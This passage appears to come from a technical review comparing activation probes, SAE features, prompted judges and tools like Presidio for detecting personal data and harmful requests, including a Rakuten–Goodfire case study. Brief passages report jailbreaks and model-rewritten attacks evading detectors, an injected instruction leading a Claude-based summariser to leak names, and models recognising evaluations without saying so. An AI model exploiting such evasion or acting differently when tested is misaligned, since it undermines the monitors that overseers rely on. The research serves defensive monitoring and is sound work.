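The activations did help on 220 requests with misleading wording. The Llama probes were fully right on 60% of them, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. One such request mentioned a report called "Current Stock" but already included the number the user wanted, so it needed no outside information. Choo and colleagues give no written-answer results for these requests and don't report answer margins for either set, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the written answers failed because of misplaced thresholds.

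If a model doesn't mention something unprompted, that is even weaker evidence that the model can't express it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. The models' replies rarely mentioned a test, but nobody had asked the models about it.

### Is the prompted judge an upper limit?

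Some researchers assume that a model can't detect harmful content better than it does when asked directly. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) prompted each of eight open models to act as a judge and treated the judge's F1 as the upper bound for any detector based on that model. It reported its own method's F1 as a percentage of the judge's.

Prefix Probing measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", compared with an agreement, such as "Sure". Despite its name, it doesn't train a classifier on activations. For each opening, it averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. The score is the average for five refusals minus the average for five agreements. If these were −1.2 and −3.0, the score would be 1.8. The method flags requests that score above a threshold.

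Because this method asks no question, it depends on the model's tendency to refuse. It could detect a request for help with a cyberattack, but probably not a phone number, which gives the model no reason to refuse. Its performance also depends on the openings. With openings written by hand, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.299, worse than guessing. An automatic search using 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests found openings that raised the AUROC to 0.840.

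Averaged over five datasets, Prefix Probing had a higher F1 than the judge on three of the eight models, even though the judge was supposed to be an upper bound. On Qwen2.5-72B, Prefix Probing scored 86.1 and the judge 84.9. The other two differences were at most half a point. Differences this small could be noise. On Qwen2.5-32B, another method that uses a different safety prompt also scored slightly higher than the judge, which suggests that the judge's prompt could be improved.

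A written verdict reflects one prompt and one threshold, so a judge's F1 shows only what one way of asking achieved. On the logic problems, both the margin and a probe gave much better verdicts than Qwen3-0.6B's written answers. The margin isn't an upper limit either, since probes with enough training data outperformed GPT-4o's margin on natural texts. Reasoning can also raise the judge's own performance further.

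A probe can still score well below that figure when its training data doesn't suit the task. Yang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on each model's activations, using three datasets, and tested it on five others. Its F1 was between 73 and 76 for all eight models, 8 to 13 points below the judge's.

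## A worked case: personal data in customer messages

Rakuten's AI agents answer messages in English and Japanese, and customers sometimes include names, addresses or phone numbers. Rakuten wanted to remove these details before they reached the outside companies that supply its language models. It began working with Goodfire on a filter in 2024, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

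The filter would run on every message, so it had to be fast and cheap to run. It also needed very high recall, because a missed phone number goes to another company, while removing an order number by mistake only makes the agent less helpful. Finally, it had to work on real messages after being trained on invented ones.

### How the filter works

Maria Keller's message would go through four steps:

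1. The system splits the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens and runs the sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each chunk.
2. It takes the activation of every token after layer 12 of 32.
3. An SAE encoder converts each activation into 32,768 features.
4. A classifier uses these features to give each token its label, such as part of a name.

Rakuten can then remove "Maria Keller" and "555-0142" and pass on the rest.

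In Goodfire's tests, neighbouring chunks overlapped by 32 tokens. A 300-token message would become three chunks, covering tokens 1–128, 97–224 and 193–300, so an address cut off at the end of one chunk could appear whole in the next. Chunking also keeps activations on a similar scale. They otherwise tend to grow as a text gets longer, which can cause errors in a probe trained on short texts.

Goodfire trained the SAE on unlabelled web text in English and Japanese. In use, the encoder keeps the highest feature scores across a whole chunk instead of a fixed number per token, so a token in an address can have more active features than a comma.

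The classifier in step 4 is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree tests one input at a time, such as whether feature 812 is above 0.4. This suits SAE features because each ideally tracks a single recognisable thing. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The random forest worked best on SAE features, and XGBoost on raw activations.

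### From invented messages to real ones

Goodfire tested its detectors on three kinds of messages: synthetic messages like the training data, synthetic messages written to match Rakuten's traffic in format and mix of personal data, and real messages, which varied more in length and format.

The SAE probe had higher recall than the probe on raw activations, and the difference was greatest on real messages. Two attention probes did better than the raw probe but worse than the SAE probe. One of them also used SAE features, so the SAE probe's lead must have come partly from its classifier.

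On messages like the training data, the SAE probe beat the raw probe in Japanese and in mixed text, but not in English alone. Goodfire warns that the Japanese result isn't directly comparable, because it used a different version of Llama 3.1 8B and a larger SAE. The English comparison didn't include real messages. Still, the study gives companies that handle only English messages little reason to add an SAE to their probes.

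The fine-tuned DeBERTa model had the same recall as the SAE probe on exact matches and higher recall on partial matches. A method gets a partial match if it flags at least half of a detail's tokens with any personal-data label.

A detector that flags "14 Alder Lane" but not "Dublin" fails the exact match but passes the partial one. If it flags the whole address and the word "to" before it, it also fails the exact match, although no personal data gets through. If "Maria" and "Keller" are one token each, flagging only "Maria" passes the partial match, although the surname gets through. Neither rule directly measures Rakuten's main concern, which was personal data slipping past the filter. The share of sensitive tokens that the filter leaves in would be a more direct measure.

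DeBERTa may have benefited from being able to use the words on both sides of a token, while Llama can use only those before it. If a message begins with "Jordan", the words that show whether this is a person or a country come too late to affect Llama's activation for that token.

Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is better in some settings but argues that probes are more flexible. An operator who already runs a sidecar can add a probe for another property without changing the existing ones, while training a fine-tuned model further could make it worse at its original task.

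### Why SAE features may have helped here

The SAE result surprised Goodfire, because Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues had found no such advantage. Goodfire offers four possible explanations:

- The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies.
- Its SAE had 8 features for each number in the activation, while most earlier ones had 32. A larger SAE may split one concept into many narrow features, which a small training set can't cover.
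- Its probes classified single tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Many of its messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

The English-only result fits the last explanation best. The SAE had also learned from unlabelled Japanese text, which gave the SAE probe information that the raw probe lacked. Classifying single tokens can't be the only reason SAE probes sometimes outperform raw probes, because Tillman and Mossing found that they also did so when classifying whole passages. Goodfire didn't vary these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from its experiments which of them mattered.

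Goodfire also mislabelled between 1% and 50% of its training data and found that SAE probes generally performed better under these conditions, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful advantage, but they flipped labels, whereas Goodfire replaced one type of personal data label with another, for example by labelling a phone number as an address. Goodfire never labelled a phone number as harmless, which would be the more damaging mistake for a filter that removes everything it flags.

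In most of the label-noise tests, Goodfire used random forests for both the SAE probes and the raw-activation probes, although XGBoost had worked better on raw activations. This choice may have exaggerated the SAE probe's lead.

### What the 96% and the 51% compare

Goodfire's SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, while the prompted Llama model reached 51%. Goodfire takes this gap as a sign that activations can contain a lot of information that is hard to get through prompting alone. This may be true, but access to activations was not the only difference between the two detectors.

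Only the probe was trained on labelled messages, so the judge had no examples from which to learn whether a first name alone counts as personal data or whether a town is part of an address. Goodfire notes that fine-tuning can succeed at this task, so labels can also help a model that writes out its verdicts.

The output format may have hurt the judge as well. A probe labels tokens in place, while a judge usually has to copy out each detail. Suppose a judge finds all 100 personal details in a set of messages but gets the boundaries wrong on 49 of them. Under exact matching, its precision, recall and F1 are all 51%. Under partial matching, it could score close to 100%.

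An F1 of 51% also doesn't show which kind of error the judge made more often. A judge with 90% recall and 36% precision has about the same F1 as one with 36% recall and 90% precision. Rakuten might have been able to use the first as a rough filter, but the second would miss most personal data. A different threshold might also have changed the score, as it did for the model that answered "Yes" to every logic problem.

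Goodfire's written account doesn't give the judge's prompt, the name of the test set, or the matching rule used to calculate the two figures. If the test messages resembled the synthetic training data, the probe had a further advantage. The comparison shows that this probe worked far better than this use of Llama 3.1 8B, but not how well the model could have done with a detailed definition and a less strict output format.

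Other researchers' results suggest that format and scoring matter a great deal. On one task in *PII-Bench* (2025), a set of tests on protecting personal data in user requests, a small Llama 3.1 model had an F1 of 0.42 with a plain prompt and 0.53 when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o had 0.72 with the plain prompt. Goodfire's 51% is therefore believable for a small model.

But Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B could detect about 87% of people's names. They tested it on short English texts, using a detailed prompt from an existing privacy tool, and counted a name as found if it appeared anywhere in the model's list of detections. Names are only one kind of personal data, so the result doesn't refute Goodfire's figure, but it does show that the same model can look much better on an easier task with more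 lenient scoring.

### The claimed saving

Goodfire mainly claims that the probe is cheaper than stronger judges. The research post reports that it is 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, while the Goodfire customer story gives a range of 15 to 500 times. Neither page explains why the lower figures differ.

Goodfire also measured the probe's cost savings only against judges. The smaller DeBERTa would probably cost less to run than the probe if the shop needs only this one detector.

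Both accounts come from interested parties. Goodfire sells the technology, Rakuten adopted it, and employees of both companies wrote the research post, which Goodfire published on its website. The customer story credits the system with "best-in-class recall", although DeBERTa equalled or beat it in the research post. The deployment is good evidence that the filter was practical enough for a large company to use, but neither account reports how much personal data the filter misses in live traffic.

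### Prompted models against ordinary tools

Companies removed personal data from text long before they could prompt language models. A common tool is Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft. It uses fixed patterns to find details such as email addresses. For details without a fixed form, it uses an entity recogniser, a small model trained to label names and places.

Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, compared Presidio with prompted models on 1,000 online tutoring sessions. The setting is a hard one because mathematics is full of numbers that resemble personal data, much as the shop's order number resembles a phone number. These are the results with a plain prompt that listed the types of personal data to find:

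| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 25% | 75% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91% | 73% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 76% | 82% |

The prompted models removed far less harmless text than Presidio, but they didn't find more personal data. The differences in recall were small enough to be noise. Even the best model missed about a quarter of the personal details, so none would clearly meet Rakuten's demand for very high recall.

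Much of Presidio's poor precision came from the date category, where it wrongly flagged 3,386 pieces of text. Only a handful of dates in the collection counted as personal data. Based on the error counts that Zhou and colleagues report, ignoring dates would raise Presidio's F1 from 38% to about 67%, and ignoring driving licence numbers as well would raise it to about 72%, close to GPT-5.2's score. An operator could find such a fault by checking a small sample of flagged messages.

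Zhou and colleagues credit much of the improvement to prompts that took account of the mathematical setting, but the wording played a smaller role in their own results. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.818 with the plain prompt, 0.796 with a prompt that warned about mathematical numbers, and 0.821 when the prompt also marked which messages were mathematical. These differences are well within the margin of error. GPT-5.2 gained more, from 0.732 to 0.758.

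The way the researchers built the test may also have favoured language models. They had only copies of the messages from which the tutoring company had already removed suspected personal data. A language model judged which removals were correct and invented replacements for the missing details. The researchers checked its work on a sample of 100 sessions and refined its instructions before running it on the rest.

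### Names that look like something else

A detector can do well on common names and still systematically miss the names of some customers. Pham and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names, such as the woman's name "Italys", that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a disease, a mineral or a bacterium. They put each name into short texts that would make sense with either meaning, then tested 12 prompted models and two conventional tools, the open-source entity recogniser Flair and the commercial product PrivateAI.

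| Detector | Recall, common names | Recall, ambiguous names | False share of detected names, ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.6% | 86% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72% | 0.02% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 69% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 87% | 4.53% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 83% | 0% |
| PrivateAI | 99.5% | 72% | 0% |

Flair found more of the ambiguous names than GPT-5 or GPT-4o did, so a large general model isn't always better than an older, specialised one. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recall on ambiguous names, but it also returned names that weren't in the text.

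The texts were deliberately difficult, and the 204 volunteers who read some of them identified only about two-thirds of the ambiguous names. The recall figures are therefore a poor estimate of performance on ordinary messages. The gap in recall between common and ambiguous names is more informative because it shows who would get less protection. A shop could check for this gap by including unusual names from its own customer base in its test messages.

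Adding one example to the prompt helped some models a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 78% to 95% on the ambiguous names when the prompt included a sentence about "Italys" with the correct answer. But the example closely resembled the test texts, and an operator wouldn't normally know in advance which names a model will miss.

Instructions inside a message can also mislead a judge. Pham and colleagues tested this on Clio, which uses Anthropic's Claude to summarise conversations and is meant to leave out personal details. When their messages asked the assistant to help paraphrase a text and keep a particular name intact, the share of summaries that included an ambiguous name rose from 3.9% to 18.2%. An ordinary probe has no written instructions for a customer's message to interfere with, but the researchers didn't test whether such requests affect probes in other ways.

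### A ready-made classifier

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model already trained to label personal data, which gave operators another option that needs neither a judge nor a training set. OpenAI (2026) built it from a small language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a classifier and letting the model use the words on both sides of each token. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token.

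Privacy Filter labels each token with the type of personal detail it belongs to and its position in that detail. In Keller's message, "Maria" would be the beginning of a name and "Keller" the end. The program then picks the most likely sequence of labels that makes sense, so a name can't end before it begins. An operator can adjust this step to favour recall or precision without retraining the model. Goodfire's probe has no position labels, so one wrong label in the middle of an address could split it in two.

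*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation, compared Privacy Filter with GPT-4o, Presidio and two other entity recognisers, none of them trained on the test data. Privacy Filter did best on a set of customer-support texts, where it scored 0.596, and on two other collections of structured synthetic data. GPT-4o did best on medical, legal and financial texts, where its scores ranged from 0.576 to 0.702.

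Most of these winning scores are far below Goodfire's 96%, but Goodfire trained its probe on labels made for the task. A detector without such training can lose points just because its definition of personal data differs from the one used in the test. Privacy Filter's definition is also fixed unless the operator fine-tunes the model. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may do worse on non-English text and non-Latin scripts, so Rakuten would need to test it carefully on Japanese.

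None of these detectors identifies which details the agent needs. If a customer asks Rakuten to send a parcel to a new address, removing the address may make the request impossible to fulfil. *PII-Bench* includes a task on identifying the personal details that matter to a user's request. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.627 on this task, compared with 0.951 for people.

### Independent evidence on probes

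The tests above cover prompted models and trained recognisers. There is much less independent evidence on probes for personal data. The perfect scores in *Speculative Probing* may be partly due to how the documents were made. *Speculative Probing* created each positive by inserting a whole document full of personal data into a longer, unrelated one, but inserted nothing into the negatives. A probe could therefore have succeeded by detecting an abrupt change of subject. A fairer test would insert an unrelated passage without personal data into the negatives, and a harder one would hide a single phone number in an otherwise ordinary message.

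*PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025) used probes and SAE features to stop a model from revealing email addresses it had memorised. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on emails from the company Enron and prompted it with unfinished sentences such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". The model gave the correct address for 5.15% of the prompts. The researchers then trained a probe on each layer to find the layer where texts with and without email addresses were easiest to separate, and trained an SAE on that layer. Shifting the features most active on email addresses reduced the leaks to zero, while average accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 58.5% to 58.2%.

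A similar adjustment to the raw activations reduced the leaks to 0.03%, so the SAE added little in that comparison. The work also provides little evidence about detection. Frikha and colleagues used a fixed text pattern to label their probes' training texts, and an operator looking for email addresses in customer messages could use such a pattern directly.

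## Testing detectors on inputs unlike the training data

A detector's score on texts like its training data is a poor guide to how it will do on live traffic, which contains topics, lengths and formats that its designer didn't anticipate. Probes are especially vulnerable to this distribution shift because they learn the property entirely from labelled examples. Prompted judges don't need labelled examples, but the shift can also affect them because their designers choose the wording and threshold by looking at particular texts.

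Detectors can be much less accurate on prompts from collections not used in training. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harmful request, such as employment scams or weapons. The probes were 90% accurate on average on held-out prompts from the same collections as the training data. The researchers then combined the probes into one detector, which used the highest of the 55 scores. Its average accuracy was 65% on 100 harmful prompts and 100 school mathematics problems from other collections, where guessing would give 50%.

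The 90% figure is for single probes and the 65% figure is for the combination, so combining them may have caused part of the drop. Each probe also had only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts in total for training, validation and testing. On the other hand, school mathematics is an easy set of negatives, since nothing in it sounds harmful.

Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a public collection in which harmless and harmful prompts contain the same alarming words. The Llama 3.1 8B probe had an AUROC of 0.908 on kinds of XSTest prompt that it hadn't trained on, but only 0.669 on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench. McKenzie and colleagues used a larger training set, and their probe's AUROC fell less, from above 0.99 on synthetic messages like its training data to an average of 0.916 on six outside datasets.

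Some detectors with favourable results were tested only on texts like their training data. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, also probed Llama 3.1 8B and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three safety collections. But they trained a separate probe for each collection and tested it on other texts from the same collection. They compared two of these scores with published scores for fine-tuned safety classifiers, some of which may never have trained on those collections. The results show that the probes learned each collection well, but not how they would perform on a different one.

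### A test procedure

The shop could test a detector for its support messages in six steps:

1. **Hold out whole kinds of text.** A random split puts near-copies of the training messages into the test set. The shop could instead train on chat messages and test on emails, or keep every spelled-out phone number out of training. Tsatsos sorted XSTest into eight groups and tested on one group at a time. "How can I kill a Python process?" was always in the same group as "How can I kill a person?", so a probe could not learn about "kill" from one and use it on the other.
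2. **Set the threshold on different texts from the test.** Kramár and colleagues set theirs using ordinary requests that had nothing to do with coding, then measured false alarms on coding requests.
3. **Include harmless texts that sound harmful.** For the shop, these would be messages full of order numbers, prices and street names that belong to nobody. False alarms on them need a figure of their own, because a large set of easy negatives would hide them.
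4. **Run a keyword baseline and a fine-tuned classifier on the same texts.** The keyword baseline shows how much the wording alone gives away, and the fine-tuned classifier shows what else the labels could have bought.
5. **Check the labels by hand.** Two people label a sample independently, and the tester compares their answers with each other and with the dataset's labels.
6. **Report each kind of text separately**, with the number of texts behind each figure.

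Both baselines in step 4 need some care. The word-counting classifier that McKenzie and colleagues used to filter their synthetic messages was 88.9% accurate on them. A test on similar messages would therefore have suggested that keywords were nearly sufficient, but they weren't on the outside datasets. Their fine-tuned classifiers were sensitive to training settings. Changing one setting for Gemma-3-12B raised its AUROC on one development set from below 0.7 to about 0.9, so a researcher who stopped at the worse setting would have made the comparison too favorable to the probe.

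The number of harmless texts limits which false positive rates a test can measure. If a detector's true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless texts will usually give a result between about 0.4% and 1.6%. One of the six outside datasets has only 86 test texts, half of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm among those 43 gives a rate of 2.3%.

### Probes and judges on high-stakes conversations

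The six datasets cover general conversations with an assistant, conversations where an assistant uses software tools, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to draw out harmful replies. The datasets differ from the synthetic training messages in subject and length. The average text has 23 tokens in one dataset and 804 in another, compared with 99 in the training data.

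McKenzie and colleagues used portions of four datasets to choose their probe design. The same four helped them choose prompts for the judges. They left the mental health posts and the harmful prompts untouched until the final test. These are the average AUROC scores across all six:

| Model | Probe on the model | Prompted judge | Judge that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
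| Gemma-3-12B | not tested | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.928 |

The main probe, on Llama-3.3-70B, performed about as well as the two smaller judges and worse than the two larger ones. It beat every one-billion-parameter model, whether prompted or fine-tuned. It did worse than Llama-3.1-8B but better than Gemma-3-12B, the medium-sized fine-tuned classifiers.

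In another passage, McKenzie and colleagues give different scores for two of the judges, 0.929 for prompted Llama-3.3-70B and 0.877 for prompted Llama-3.1-8B. The larger judge beats its probe with either score. The smaller judge beats its probe with one score and loses to it with the other, so this comparison is best treated as a tie.

In both sets of figures, moving from the 8B to the 70B Llama raised the judge's AUROC by about 0.05 and the probe's by 0.03. This weakly suggests that judges gain more from a better model, but only two models were compared. The judges in this study and in the Gemini study below date from 2024 and 2025, and a current model might widen the gap.

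The results also differed widely among the six datasets behind the average. The probes beat everything except prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the prompts written to draw out harmful replies, but nearly every other detector beat them on the mental health posts. There, the probes raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?", and on long posts that mixed depressive episodes with details about coping. In the conversations with software tools, they tended to miss cases, because a routine request for a share price can be high-stakes if the assistant works for a trading company.

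### Whom the labels favour

GPT-4o labelled both the training messages and the texts in the outside datasets as high-stakes or not. A probe or fine-tuned classifier that learned GPT-4o's peculiarities in training would therefore be marked correct for reproducing them in the test.

The prompted judges were not trained on these labels, but McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to choose each judge's prompt. A judge is also a language model given a short description of "high-stakes", much like the labeller, so it may interpret the phrase as GPT-4o does. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and DeepSeek V3, both allowed to reason, scored 0.960 and 0.958, no better than plain Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers attribute this partly to different interpretations of a subjective concept and partly to less work on those prompts. If they are right about the interpretations, the test lowers a model's score when its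 answers differ from GPT-4o's, even where GPT-4o is wrong.

It is hard to tell whether all this helps the probes or the judges more. It clearly hurts any detector that uses its own definition of high-stakes, including a careful human reviewer.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on 20 texts per dataset. Their own labels agreed with GPT-4o's 87% of the time, more often than with each other's (78%). Agreement was lowest on the prompts written to draw out harmful replies, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% between annotators. Still, someone who labelled the way these annotators did would be marked wrong on about one text in eight, which is a lot of noise when the detectors being compared are a few hundredths of AUROC apart.

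To find out which of two detectors is more accurate, people need to label only the texts on which the detectors disagree, since the other texts affect both accuracies equally. Labeling a smaller sample of the texts on which they agree would help estimate how often both are wrong.

The researchers also used GPT-4o's ratings to decide which texts to keep in the test. As with the training messages, they dropped texts with middling stakes, and they balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. This keeps the labels clean, but an operator can't drop ambiguous messages from live traffic, so all the detectors would probably do worse there.

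### What the figures mean for a million messages

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model detector caught 55%. If a service received a million messages, of which 1,000 were high-stakes, either detector would wrongly flag about 9,990 of the other 999,000 at that rate.

| | Probe | Best language-model detector |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages caught | 430 | 550 |
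| High-stakes messages missed | 570 | 450 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.1% | 5.2% |

A reviewer would need to read about 24 of the probe's flags, or 19 of the other detector's, to find one real case. On a balanced test set, 98% of the probe's flags would be correct at the same threshold.

For half of the probe's flags to be correct at the same recall, it could raise only 430 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.04%. A test with 10,000 harmless messages would produce about four false alarms at that rate, too few to distinguish it from 0.02% or 0.08%. An operator who needs a rate this low has to measure it on a very large sample of ordinary traffic. Such a sample is easy to collect, and if positives are rare enough, people only need to label the messages the detector flags.

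The 43% and 55% probably overstate the recall an operator would get. Researchers normally compute recall at a fixed false positive rate by choosing the threshold on the test set, which an operator can't do with future messages. The probes' scores were also badly calibrated on some datasets, and mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's ratings, so a threshold chosen on the synthetic messages could have given lower recall.

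McKenzie and colleagues conclude that their probes and most of the other detectors could not work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They consider a false positive rate of 20% to 40% reasonable if a flag only sends the message on for closer examination.

### Nine kinds of text for one detector

Kramár and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They used detectors designed to identify requests for help with cyberattacks and measured errors on nine kinds of text, including four not used to train the main probes. The long texts averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of computer code with a request placed somewhere in it.

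The table compares two prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, with two probes. The selected probe, which the researchers chose for further experiments, uses attention and rolling means. The figures are false positive rates for harmless texts and the share missed for attacks.

| Kind of text | In training? | Flash | Pro | Selected probe | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | yes | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
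| Ordinary long requests | no | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless security questions | yes | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | 19.7% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Short attacks | yes | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Long attacks | no | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
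| Attacks rewritten by a model | no | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| **Weighted total** | | **2.04%** | **2.21%** | **2.64%** | **6.18%** |

The total is not the share of texts that a detector gets wrong. It uses the same weights as the researchers' choice of threshold, and the published totals fit a formula that averages the rates within each group before weighting them:

total = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 2 × security false alarms + 5 × missed attacks) / 57

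On average, Flash flagged 0.5% of ordinary traffic and 16.9% of harmless security questions, and it missed 11.5% of attacks. Together, these averages give 2.04%. The selected probe flagged fewer harmless security questions (about 9.1%), but it flagged about twice as much ordinary traffic (about 1.0%) and missed more attacks (about 16.5%).

A total like this can hide near-complete failure on one kind of input. The mean linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks, as expected when averaging over so much code, but this added only 1.7 points to its total. An attention probe trained on short texts missed 88% of the long attacks, yet its total (3.53%) was better than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%), a smaller judge that missed 55% of them.

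Training on long texts cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%. The selected probe, which uses short windows, missed 3.0% without such training. A low miss rate alone is weak evidence that a probe works, because one MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long texts.

Whether a kind of text was in the training data only weakly predicted how well the selected probe handled it. The probe did well on known jailbreaks even though the training data contained none. It did poorly on attacks over several turns, possibly because the training set included only 41 of them. Deliberate evasion makes both probes and prompted judges less accurate, and no detector in the study caught all of the disguised attacks.

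Some of these percentages are based on few texts. All the rates for harmless security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set has 61 conversations. If so, Flash produced 12 false alarms on this set and the selected probe produced 7.

### The claim that the probes beat the judges

In Kramár and colleagues' main table, no probe has a lower total error than Flash (2.04%) or Pro (2.21%). Yet they write that one probe, with a total error of 2.50%, "outperforms all LLMs", and a figure caption also says their probes perform better than language models. Elsewhere they describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro and better than Flash Lite, which matches the table much more closely.

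The stronger wording may be left over from the researchers' earlier weighting, which counted missed attacks less heavily. With those weights, the selected probe had a total error of 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%.

The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted relative to false alarms, so an operator whose priorities differ from Google's would need to recompute it with its own weights. The comparison also favors the probes for a reason unrelated to activations. When the weights changed, the researchers chose new thresholds for the probes, but they couldn't do the same for the judges, which returned only a verdict in words. They could have adjusted a judge's threshold too if they had scored it by its answer margin.

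The error bars are wide enough that even the order in the main table is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the intervals overlap in their plot of error against cost. The intervals also measure different things for probes and judges. A probe's interval shows how much the result would change if they trained another hundred seeds and picked the best, while a judge's shows the uncertainty from having a limited number of test texts. The probes were tested on the same texts, but their intervals leave out this second source of uncertainty, so their real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.

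The researchers selected their probe after seeing test results, which tends to make a chosen design look slightly better than it is. The AlphaEvolve search, which produced a probe with a total error of 2.53%, used some long texts to score its candidates, so long texts weren't entirely new to that design.

The gap between the better probes and the simple ones is much more certain. In resampling tests, the selected probe beat the mean linear probe every time, while which of the top probes came first was close to chance. For this task, the evidence suggests that a well-designed probe performs about as well as a medium-sized or large judge, with the judges slightly ahead, and it rules out the mean linear probe for long texts.

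### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

The Gemini judges flagged between 7% and 26% of harmless security questions, so probes aren't the only detectors that raise such false alarms. Tsatsos found higher rates with small linear probes, each trained on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested on 1,319 harmless but alarming prompts and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench. For comparison, he trained a text-only classifier on counts of short character sequences in the same XSTest prompts.

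| Detector | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of 500 everyday instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. Judging by the results on the alarming prompts, however, they would block about a third of the harmless requests that mention a sensitive subject. A test with only everyday instructions as negatives would have missed this problem and made the probes look like good detectors.

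Comparing the probes with the text-only classifier partly explains this. On XSTest, the probes beat the classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, which is good evidence that they had learned something beyond the words. On OR-Bench, their lead was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, where the two intervals overlap. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. However, OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so the probes may be right to flag some of the prompts labeled harmless.

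Thresholds carried over to new data worse than rankings did. As described in the first section, recall fell from 90% on XSTest to between 19% and 34% on OR-Bench, because the toxic OR-Bench prompts got lower scores. Part of this drop in recall may come from setting the threshold on the probes' training prompts, where scores tend to be too confident. The shop would have the same problem if it set a threshold on its invented messages and never rechecked it.

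Changing the model has a similar effect. Tsatsos applied each probe, without retraining, to two later versions of its model: a chat version and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. In these versions, the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. The probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, with changes in AUROC between −0.015 and +0.053 across both collections. But on the DeepSeek versions, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts at the old threshold, up from 29% to 42%. An operator who updates the model may be able to keep the probe's weights, but should reset its threshold using fresh texts.

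## What each method costs to run

Goodfire claims savings of 10 to 500 times, while McKenzie and colleagues say their probes are around a million times more efficient than model judges of similar accuracy. Both claims can be right because the two groups count different things. Comparing them requires knowing how much compute it takes to process one token.

### Operations per token

For each token, a language model multiplies almost every weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations per weight, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token, or about 16 billion for Llama 3.1 8B.

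A model needs about 2*N* operations per token, where *N* counts only the parameters it uses for that token. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 26 billion parameters that activates 3.8 billion at a time. It needs about 7.6 billion operations per token, not 52 billion, though all 26 billion parameters must still fit in memory.

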